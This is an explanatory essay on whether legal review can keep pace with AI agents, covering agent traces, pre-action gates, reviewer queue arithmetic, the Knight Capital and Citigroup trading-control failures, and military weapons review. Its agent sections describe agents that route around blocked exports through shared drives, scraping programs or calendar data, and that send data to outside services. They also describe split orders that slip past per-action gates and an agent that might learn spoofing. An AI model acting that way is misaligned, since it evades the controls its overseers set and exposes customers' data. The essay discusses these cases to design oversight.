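# Can Legal Review Keep Pace with AI Agents That Act in Parallel and at Machine Speed?

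## How lawyers review conduct and how AI agents act

In legal review, a lawyer or a court decides whether conduct is lawful. The reviewer establishes the facts, finds the relevant statutes and earlier decisions, and reaches a judgement. Companies ask for legal review before they sign a contract, launch a product or hand over data. Courts and regulators review conduct afterwards, when someone complains.

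An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out a sequence of actions to complete a task. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as a database query, a web request or an email. Programmers adopted agents first. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

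Lawyers mostly take questions one at a time and reason from how earlier ones were decided. An AI agent can take dozens of actions in a few minutes, choosing them as it goes, and a company can run many agents at once. Legal departments, regulators and the firms that build agents now face the practical question of whether lawyers can still judge such conduct, and how much of that work software can do for them.

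### One question in a legal department

Suppose a sales manager wants to email her company's quarterly report to an outside distributor, and asks the legal department whether she may.

At intake, her question goes to a shared inbox, where a lawyer or paralegal ranks it against everything else waiting there. Natalie Kim, drawing on her time as a company's vice-president for legal affairs, writes in *If a Tsunami Is Coming, Do You Row Faster?* that most legal departments rank by urgency and risk, and that both come from outside the department, such as from a counterparty's deadline or a colleague's anxiety.

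The lawyer next establishes the facts, such as whether the report names customers, whether it contains figures the company has not published, and whether the distributor has signed a confidentiality agreement. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), described this stage as "the first step in the resolution of any legal problem", and the case gives an idea of how long it can take. In January 1976 accountants at a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, found payments to foreign officials and told the general counsel, Gerard Thomas. He consulted outside lawyers and the chairman. The lawyers sent a questionnaire to all the company's foreign general and area managers, then interviewed them and some 33 other officers and employees. Upjohn sent a preliminary report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, on 26 March, and had to amend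 it on 28 July to disclose more payments. That was a large investigation, but the order of work is the same for the sales manager's email.

The lawyer can search for the law only once she has the facts. If the report names customers, she checks data-protection statutes and the confidentiality clauses in their contracts. If it contains unpublished figures and the company is listed on a stock exchange, she checks securities law. She reads decisions in which courts applied those texts to similar facts. Then she advises, usually with conditions. Her answer might be yes, provided the customer table is removed and the distributor signs first. Finally, someone with the authority to sign off accepts the remaining risk and records the decision.

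These stages happen in sequence because each one needs the result of the one before. The lawyer cannot know which statutes to read until she knows what is in the report, and she may find a contract clause that she has to ask the manager about. Hiring more lawyers lets a department handle more questions at once, but each question still takes about as long because someone has to consider the facts and the law together. Interruptions add more time. Kim describes a lawyer who leaves a difficult negotiation for an urgent request and has to reconstruct the facts, the risks and the open points when she returns.

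The answer the manager gets is also narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that an earlier decision binds a later court only where the facts are the same in all relevant respects, and lawyers spend much of their effort arguing over which respects are relevant. In one of its examples, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. Lawyers could read that ruling as covering drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if a manufacturer is careless. A later court can also distinguish the earlier case by pointing to a new fact and ruling more narrowly. For example, suppose a court has held that a person who received trust property as a gift, in breach of the trust, must return it. A later court may let another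 recipient keep such a gift because she had already relied on it, for instance by pledging it as security for a loan.

Advice inside a company doesn't bind courts, but lawyers are as cautious about applying it to new facts as they are with court rulings. Approval to share a file containing no customer names with a distributor that has signed an agreement is little guide to whether a distributor without the agreement can be approved. The Supreme Court was similarly cautious about its own ruling in *Upjohn*. It wrote that it sits "to decide concrete cases and not abstract propositions of law", and it declined to lay down rules for every future question about lawyers' confidential communications within companies.

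Few published figures show how long legal review takes. *Using Exploratory and Inferential Analytics to Improve Legal Service Delivery*, a self-published case study, covers 123 requests to the legal department of Nigerian Breweries between January 2025 and April 2026. For the 85 requests with usable dates, the median turnaround was 3 days, but a minority of slow requests raised the mean to 9.7 days. Of all 123 requests, 67 were marked as delayed in the records. One company's records are not enough to generalize from, though the pattern would surprise few lawyers elsewhere.

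Staffing figures are firmer. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *2025 ACC Law Department Management Benchmarking Report* (2025) surveyed 395 departments and found a median of five lawyers and eight legal staff in total. Companies with revenue under $1 billion had a median of two lawyers, and those above $20 billion had 70. The next edition, Major, Lindsey & Africa's *2026 ACC Law Department Benchmarking Report* (2026), reported a median of 367 employees per lawyer, up from 300. In a survey of 467 professionals by Streamline AI, for *The True Business Cost of Legal Friction*, 66% admitted to going around formal legal channels at least occasionally to keep a project moving. Streamline AI sells software to legal departments and benefits from a high figure, so this one may be somewhat inflated.

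### The same task in the hands of an agent

An agent might be given the whole job of preparing the quarterly report and sending it to the distributor. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses nearly the same example. Its agent reads the customer database, queries the financial databases, fetches competitors' figures from the web, draws charts and emails the result. Nobody writes these steps down beforehand. The language model picks each one after it receives the result of the last, and the same agent may take a different route on another run. The sequence of steps in one run is its execution path, and the paths these researchers have seen range from a handful of steps to thousands.

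An agent can also divide the work. The session that receives the request starts three others, one for sales figures, one for competitors and one for charts, and they run at the same time. When one is blocked, it looks for another way. If the customer database does not allow a table to be exported, the session may find a copy on a shared drive or write a short program that collects the same rows one by one. The session that draws the charts may send the figures to an outside service that makes better charts. Within ten minutes of a one-sentence instruction, the company has read customer data, copied it, passed some of it to a firm unknown to the legal department, and emailed a distributor.

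*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI). A single request led on average to 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes. The number of calls varied widely, as half of all requests needed two or fewer while the busiest 1% needed at least 113. Whole sessions were as uneven, with a median of 25 calls, a mean of 101 and more than 1,400 at the 99th percentile. The researchers logged their own daily work, so the figures describe heavy, skilled users who write software.

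A single agent session mostly takes actions one at a time, as a lawyer does, but far faster. In the same logs, the model made about 1.2 tool calls per step within a session. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, describes parallel calls as "the exception, not the norm" in a later and larger pool of the data. The parallelism that matters for legal review comes from running many sessions at once.

Agents also start work without a person prompting them. *TraceDance* (2026) counted what triggered agents in logs from Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. In the OpenClaw logs, users wrote only 30.8% of the model's input turns. The rest came from the harness, the software around the model, as reminders, instructions and scheduled signals that start the agent at set times.

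### Rate, sequence and novelty

Lawyers and agents fail to fit together in three separate ways, and a cure for one does little for the others.

The simplest mismatch is that agents produce more actions than reviewers can read. In a sample of almost a million tool calls, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Its first explanation was that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible for people to approve each action once agents run long chains of them. Delayed review matters legally because some actions cannot be undone. A lawyer who finds a mistake in a draft contract can fix it, but if an agent has already sent the letter or filed the document, she can only deal with the damage. Butler (2026),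 in *How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings*, lists this irreversibility among the three main risks of agents for legal professionals.

Sequences of actions are harder to review, because steps that are each lawful can add up to something unlawful. Kaptein and colleagues note that reading a database is innocuous and emailing someone outside the company usually is too, but an email sent after the reading may disclose confidential data. In their starker example, a bank's advisory staff know about pending deals and its traders must not, and the bank gives each side its own agent. The advisory agent looks at deal data, then asks the trading agent for help with a task, and the reply leaves confidential material from both sides in one place. Neither agent broke a rule by itself. Reviewers who see one action at a time would approve every step, no matter how many reviewers there were. Kaptein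 and colleagues therefore want each check to take the whole sequence of actions so far as its input.

A lawyer also needs facts that resemble earlier facts, and an agent can produce ones that no precedent or past advice covers. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), nobody can list all the possible action sequences before release, because developers build agents to handle situations without step-by-step instructions. Suppose the legal department has told the sales team not to export customer records from the database. An agent is refused an export, so it rebuilds most of the customer list from calendar invitations. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the old advice covers calendars, and until someone addresses that question, there is no answer to look up.

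Courts fill such gaps slowly. Dominguez Braswell (2025), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, writes in *Law at the speed of innovation* that American courts are deliberative by design and backlogged, and that judges, as generalists, cannot look closely into every new technology that comes before them. She suggests a specialised tribunal as one possible remedy. It might give a first answer sooner, but it would still rule on concrete facts after the event.

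Most court cases set no precedent and depend on who did what, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Most of what an agent does on a given day also resembles what it did the day before. The difficulty is identifying the exceptions. Kim says that legal departments receive a growing number of AI-written requests, and that lawyers cannot tell which ones carry real risk without looking at them, which uses up their scarce attention.

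### Gates, coded rules and two kinds of approval

Companies have mostly responded with software. A pre-action gate is a check outside the agent that allows, blocks or holds an action before it takes effect. For example, a mail server might hold every message from an agent to an address outside the company. Policy-as-code means rules written so that a computer can evaluate them and allow or deny an action, such as "deny if the recipient is external and the file is labeled confidential". An automated compliance check is software that tests actions or records against a legal or company requirement, before or after the fact, such as a nightly script that lists customer records the company has kept past their deletion date. These terms overlap, since a gate often uses policy-as-code to decide which actions to allow.

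In *SARC*, a design for controls on agents, Besanson (2026) explains that a control's position matters because a gate can stop a forbidden payment, while an audit afterward can only stop the next one. He estimates that simple checks at a gate take microseconds to a few milliseconds, compared with tens of seconds for a strong language model to choose the next step, so software can easily keep up with the rate at which agents act.

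Automated legal review is limited by what a computer can evaluate. Lawyers distinguish rules, which depend on facts fixed in advance, from standards, which require judgement about the circumstances. The European Union's data-protection law uses both in one sentence, which requires a company to report a data breach to the authority "without undue delay" (a standard) and, where feasible, within 72 hours (a rule). A computer can check whether 72 hours have passed, but whether a delay was undue depends on what the company knew and what it was doing about the breach.

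Programmers can code a legal standard only after someone has turned it into a rule. For example, the EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems. For an agent that buys supplies, Besanson interprets this as a requirement to hold every purchase order of €50,000 or more until a manager decides, and to refuse the order if no decision arrives within 600 seconds. To apply the rule, the system needs to know only the type of action and the amount. The €50,000 and the 600 seconds are not in the law; the company chooses them in consultation with its lawyers. Besanson says that his system checks conduct against the coded rule, and that legal review, and in the end regulators and courts, must determine whether the rule states the law correctly. The rule also checks each order separately, so two orders of €30,000 to the same supplier would both go through.

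Besanson opposes using a second language model to catch what the coded rule misses, because such a check roughly doubles the time per step and is as unpredictable as the agent it is supposed to control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) allows one exception, for cases where no single record holds the evidence, such as a series of permitted actions that together get around a control. Both positions seem right for the cases they address. An amount threshold needs no language model, but detecting a split order may well require something that can read the whole file.

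Gates also differ in what a person approves. Under case-by-case approval, someone decides on each action separately, as when a lawyer reads each confidentiality agreement before it goes out. Under category approval, one decision covers a whole class of future actions, as when a lawyer approves a standard form once and anyone may then send it unaltered. Court officials in Palm Beach County, Florida, have used category approval extensively. Butler reports that they spent weeks if not months testing an agent that classifies incoming court filings, extracts their data and routes them, and have since let it process up to 5 million documents.

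According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person who approves an agent's high-level plan "cannot catch a low-level argument error", meaning a wrong value in a single tool call, while a person who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Reviewers also pay less attention as requests pile up, an effect known as approval fatigue, so they can catch more by reviewing less. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 experiment in which reviewers who got only selected cases detected about 15% more than reviewers who got everything, at the same rate of false alarms.

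### How many reviewers it would take

If a company runs 50 agents and each performs 40 consequential actions an hour, together they perform 2,000 actions an hour. At five minutes per action, reviewing them all would take 10,000 minutes. Keeping pace would require about 167 people reviewing without a break, while the median legal department has five lawyers.

Suppose a gate in front of the reviewers settles 99% of actions by coded rule and escalates the other 1%, or 20 an hour, to a person. One reviewer handles 12 an hour, so two are enough.

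They suffice on paper, anyway. Escalations come in bunches, and some arrive while both reviewers are busy. Besanson treats the problem as a queue and uses the standard formula for several servers, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that the time to answer one varies at random around its average. The mean wait before anyone opens a request is

W = P / (cμ − λ)

where λ is the number of requests an hour, c the number of reviewers, μ the number each can handle in an hour, and P the probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy. For two reviewers P equals 2ρ² / (1 + ρ), where ρ = λ / (cμ) is the share of total capacity in use. With 20 requests an hour and capacity for 24, ρ is 0.833 and P is 0.758. Dividing 0.758 by the spare capacity of 4 an hour gives 0.19 hours, a little over 11 minutes. An agent in this company acts every 90 seconds, so if it stops to wait it loses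 the time of seven or eight actions.

The wait is sensitive to small changes. A third reviewer cuts the average to about one minute. With two reviewers, each request waits 26 minutes if the gate escalates 1.1% of actions instead of 1%, and at 1.2% the queue grows without end. The queue also grows without end if the reviewers become more careful and take six minutes over each request instead of five. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical study of workflows that mix people and AI, finds more generally that extra minutes on one AI draft push the whole system towards capacity and lengthen the wait for everything else. If the agents work through the night, staffing two posts around the clock takes more than eight people on 40-hour weeks, which is the entire staff of the median legal department.

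*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a fixed limit on each reviewer's load, beyond which the company must slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Besanson would refuse any action that no reviewer answers in time. With two reviewers and a ten-minute limit on the wait, about one in ten escalated actions would be refused without anyone having considered it. These refusals would let nothing unlawful through, but a good share of them would block lawful business.

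The result in this example depends heavily on the assumption of 40 consequential actions an hour. The averages from Zhu and colleagues imply that a busy agent makes roughly 150 tool calls an hour, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the calls in its sample were irreversible. Together, these figures imply that 50 busy agents take about 60 irreversible actions an hour, which five people could read without any gate. However, Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and a reversible action can still be unlawful. For example, a lawyer would want to know if an agent opened medical records it had no right to see, even if it changed nothing. The number of reviewers a company needs depends mostly on which actions it thinks a lawyer should see, and deciding that is itself legal work.

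The gate's errors matter as much as the staffing. Its false-block rate is the share of permitted actions it stops, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. In the example company that comes to about 20 an hour, enough to fill the reviewers' queue without any unlawful actions. The gate's miss rate is the share of forbidden actions it lets through. Those are among the 1,980 actions an hour that no person reads, so a short queue doesn't show that the miss rate is low. For the actions that people do read, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting some that the company already knows to be bad and counting how many the reviewers catch.

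## Knight Capital and automatic checks on stock orders

Long before AI agents existed, computers were sending orders to American stock exchanges far faster than anyone could read them. Since July 2011, a federal rule has required brokers to run automatic checks on those orders before they reach an exchange. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012, was the first firm to face enforcement under the rule.

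### Forty-five minutes of unintended trading

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was to open a program for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that settled the case, the new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function afterward.

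Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

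Staff had chances to step in. From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, employees generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

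Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had no adequate check on orders leaving it for the market. Comparing those orders with the ones that had entered the router would have revealed the fault. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades collected, but had not connected it to any system that could stop orders. At that morning's average rate, the unwanted positions would have reached $2 million in about a second.

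Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013, without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to let an independent consultant review its controls. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first under the rule.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers' orders reach the exchange unscreened, a practice known as naked access. The rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that let customers trade through that connection. Its official text appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011).

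Subsection (b) sets out a broker's general duty to have and document controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the financial, regulatory and other risks of its access. A computer cannot apply that standard, but the later subsections break part of it down into conditions that a computer can test.

Subsection (c)(1) requires a broker to set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and its systems must refuse any order that would exceed either one. If a customer has a limit of $5 million and has already used $4.8 million, the software refuses an order for $300,000. The systems must also refuse orders that are outside set limits on price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The rule calls these orders "erroneous", but software can't tell whether an order is a mistake, so it has to rely on the limits, which can be poor substitutes for that judgement.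 Knight capped its order prices at 9.5% above or below the best price on the market, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

Subsection (c)(2) requires the broker's systems to block an order unless it meets every legal requirement that applies before an order is entered. For example, before a short sale, which is a sale of shares the seller does not own, the broker must borrow the shares, arrange to borrow them, or have "reasonable grounds" to believe that it can borrow them in time for delivery. "Reasonable grounds" is another standard, and brokers commonly meet it with a daily list of shares that are easy to borrow, so the software only has to look up the stock. Knight broke this requirement too, since many of its unintended orders were short sales. The same subsection makes brokers block orders from anyone who is restricted from trading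 a particular security. A bank advising on a merger can put the companies' shares on a restricted list, and the software will block its traders' orders for those shares without needing any information about the merger.

Under subsection (d), the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it cannot rely on a customer's promise to check its own orders. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception in which a broker may hand over specific regulatory checks by contract, but only to a client that is itself a broker, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account.

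Subsection (e) requires the broker to review the system at least once a year and its chief executive to certify that the controls comply. *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, describes firms basing that certificate on periodic tests of their controls.

Legal review at Knight took place in 2011 and early 2012, months before the orders it covered. The compliance department listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that they satisfied the rule. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Its written description of the firm's systems at first left out a trading group that produced a significant share of the orders, and was still missing important systems when the chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012. The SEC found the certificate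 defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied, although the SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error.

No lawyer looked at an order on 1 August, and the rule did not require one to. The people who applied the rule used category approval, deciding in advance which accounts needed limits, how high to set them and which legal conditions to code. Category approval can keep up with any number of orders, but it is only as good as the reviewers' list of systems, which took Knight about a year to compile.

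### What the rule leaves to later surveillance

A check on a single order usually cannot detect market manipulation. A trader who wants to push a share price down may place large sell orders that she means to cancel before anyone buys, which is called spoofing. Each order can have a normal price, an acceptable size and enough credit behind it. Another trader might lawfully place and cancel the same orders because the news changed. The two traders differ in intent, and the evidence of intent is a pattern of behavior, such as how often the trader cancels and what she buys while the price is down, that does not yet exist when the first order arrives.

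The rule therefore also requires that the broker's surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades, and FINRA's guidance describes firms that review trading for potentially manipulative patterns. FINRA also runs its own surveillance across many firms. According to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a conference that it has used machine learning for this purpose for about a decade. Software can find suspicious patterns in huge numbers of records, but investigators then have to establish what the trader intended.

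Britain also makes surveillance a duty in its own right. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Citigroup's international broker £12.6 million for gaps in its surveillance for market abuse, in a case separate from the one described next.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, and so created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what each layer of controls then did:

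| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the orders, just under 14 minutes after they went out. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

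A hard block is a limit traders cannot override, while a soft block produces a warning they can dismiss. In this case, the order system showed the trader 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and overrode them without scrolling down. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second window that correctly gave the basket's value as about $196 billion. Users who approve a coding agent's prompts by habit do much the same thing.

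The trader had reason to think the order was correct, because the field used to check the basket showed minus 58 million, the expected number apart from its sign. It showed that number because a price feed was down that day and the system had filled in a price of minus one. The missing prices also disabled the most useful warning, a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million. The trader saw only a message that the system could not find the basket's value. A check designed to block orders when prices were missing would have stopped the basket at that point.

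The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value but let $196 billion through because they checked each order separately. The limit was $2 billion per order, and the 291 orders that passed averaged less than $700 million. Besanson's purchase-order rule has the same gap. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a block in London would have prevented the incident.

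Limits also go out of date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved a set percentage since the order was placed. In March 2020, when the start of the pandemic made markets volatile, the firm raised that percentage from 5% to 15%. The change made sense at the time, because a tight limit in a volatile market stops a lot of lawful trading. But nobody reviewed it before the incident two years later, when the 15% limit suspended only eight of the mistaken orders. Within eleven days of the incident, Citigroup had restored the 5% limit, cut the limit on single orders to $250 million and added a $4 billion hard block on baskets.

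People did little to fill the gaps. The desk that normally watched such orders had handed the job to another desk because staff were on leave, and the second desk did not escalate any of the 284 alerts it received about oversized orders. Its staff were phoning other parts of the firm and reading newswires to find out why the market had fallen. Another team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and the team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader had found the error alone, after noticing a position that should not have been there.

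The fines followed two years later, in May 2024. The FCA's was £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, imposed another £33.88 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), this was the Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

An order to buy or sell shares has a handful of fields, such as the security, the side, the quantity, the price and the account. Each holds a number or a code with a fixed meaning, so checking an order against a limit takes only a simple comparison. Some of an agent's tool calls are similar. A payment has an amount and a payee, and a purchase order has a supplier and a total. Agents can now place stock orders too. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect agents that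 trade shares by themselves in a separate account, as The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports. These agents send ordinary stock orders, and whichever broker passes them to an exchange must put them through the same checks as orders that a person typed.

Most of what agents do is harder to fit into fields than a stock order. An email has a recipient, which a gate can compare with a list, and a body, which may contain anything. In the quarterly report example, a gate would have to determine how much of what the agent had read remains in the text. A company can add a field by labeling its files as confidential, but somebody has to label them correctly, and a summary that the agent writes from a labeled file does not carry the label unless the system is built to pass it on.

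Another advantage of market limits is that a broker can add up the value of thousands of orders, in whatever sequence they arrive, and compare the total with a limit. There is no such total for confidentiality. A company can cap some things, such as the customer records an agent opens in an hour or the emails it sends to new addresses. Those caps would stop a runaway agent much as a capital limit would have stopped Knight's router, but they would not prevent a single email to the wrong person.

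The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, a lesson that applies almost unchanged to AI agents. A company could write such guidance now, stating who may shut down all its agents and what signs would justify doing so, without needing to understand the content of any individual action.

Even in the securities markets, agents could make laws that depend on intent harder to apply. Hall (2026), in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, observes that securities law often assumes "an identifiable human who made a decision, formed an intent" and stayed in control. Suppose an agent told to trade profitably discovers that placing and cancelling orders moves prices in its favor. Surveillance software could detect the pattern as it would a human trader's, but investigators would find no one who had meant to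 manipulate the market. They might still have a case against the firm for poor supervision, which does not require proof that anyone intended the result.

### What regulators have said about agents

FINRA's annual oversight report discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary. The Decoder lists risks that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, make decisions that are hard to follow, or leak sensitive data. FINRA recommended that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and work out where people need to oversee them. FINRA (2025) states that the report creates no new legal requirements, but existing ones still apply. Randich said, "The supervisory requirements and obligations of firms don't change because of AI."

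The SEC has taken a similar position. Its October 2026 examination priorities include checking whether firms' use of AI fits their existing compliance and supervision duties, according to the National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. The same month, the director of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for guidance, which might be "too limited and too late" (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*). That is a fair warning about how slowly rules are made, but it leaves each firm to decide what counts as a reasonable control on an agent.

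Agents that belong to customers are the harder case. According to WSB-TV's *Is agentic trading safe?*, Robinhood treats them as third-party tools and states that it does not control, supervise or audit them, and its customers bear the risk of every trade. In June 2026 seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about such products, including when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also worried that many agents trained on similar data might make the same trades at once. No single broker's limits would catch that, because each order could be small and within its customer's credit. The limits in the Market Access Rule protect the broker's capital and the market, but they do little for the customer, whose agent can lose their savings through a long series of valid orders.

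Other brokers have added their own limits. Coinbase lets users cap trade size and total spending, and Public, another American broker, requires customers to approve an agent before it goes live. Robinhood notifies customers of each trade after it is done.

Four British regulators said jointly in November 2026 that organizations remain responsible for the agents they deploy (Poultney, 2026, *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*). The FCA then issued its own guidance. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they built it or bought it, and firms must show that they understand the controls needed to manage its risks in real time and under stress. The FCA also asked firms to prepare for customers whose agents contact them, and to work out how to tell that they are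 dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. Reliable answers would give a gate some of the fields that an agent's instructions now lack, such as the name of the person the agent acts for and its spending limit.

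## Military legal review of weapons and targets

Armed forces review the legality of force in two stages. Military lawyers first review each type of weapon before troops may use it, then advise commanders on individual strikes. AI strains the first stage because engineers keep changing a weapon's software after lawyers have approved it, and the second because targeting software can propose strikes faster than a lawyer can consider them.

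### How lawyers approve a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon it develops or acquires. One state's determination does not bind others. A Red Cross commentary expresses the hope that no state will adopt a weapon without carefully exploring its legality, as quoted in *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), a report from the Lieber Institute, West Point's center for the law of war. The United States never joined the protocol, but *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) notes that it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

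*Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a Lieber Institute publication by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes how the Army reviews the legality of a weapon. The National Security Law Division conducts the review on behalf of the Judge Advocate General, the Army's most senior lawyer. Its lawyers ask whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category, such as chemical weapons. If it passes, they look at how the Army plans to use it and may recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement. The Army cannot field the weapon until the review is finished.

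Autonomous weapons also need a policy review by senior officials under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Three senior officials must verify that the system meets seven criteria before formal development starts, and officials review it again before fielding. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to run the process.

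The directive's central requirement is a standard, though a flowchart suggests a set of rules. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The vagueness is deliberate, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

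The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews of it. In mid-September, around the time of that deadline, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 text.

Published time limits for weapons reviews are rare, but one exists for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. In autumn 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told its lawyers to finish these reviews generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Time spent on testing to produce that information does not count toward the limit. Officials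 must also share completed reviews and use relevant earlier approvals to speed up comparable decisions, much as courts use precedent.

The same policy puts pressure on reviewers. An official who denies a request to use counter-drone equipment must give written reasons, and if an approving authority has not acted within 30 days, the requester alerts the Secretary's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a corrected memo dated 5 November, told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The policy does not authorize anyone to break the law, but a reviewer who takes an extra week leaves an immediate record of delay, while a hasty approval may draw no attention until the weapon goes wrong.

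### Software that changes after approval

McKee and Colclough start from a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. The enemy puts tires on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon no longer recognizes the tanks. Engineers can retrain the software to recognize them again, but they may have to do it within hours for it to be useful.

Under Army policy, if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion becomes invalid and the National Security Law Division must write a new one. It is hard to say whether retraining a weapon's software counts. After retraining, an anti-tank weapon would still be meant for tanks and its expected effects would be the same, but it might now also fire at a farm truck carrying tires. The Army's test depends on what people intend and expect, so it could miss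 the unexpected changes that create the legal danger.

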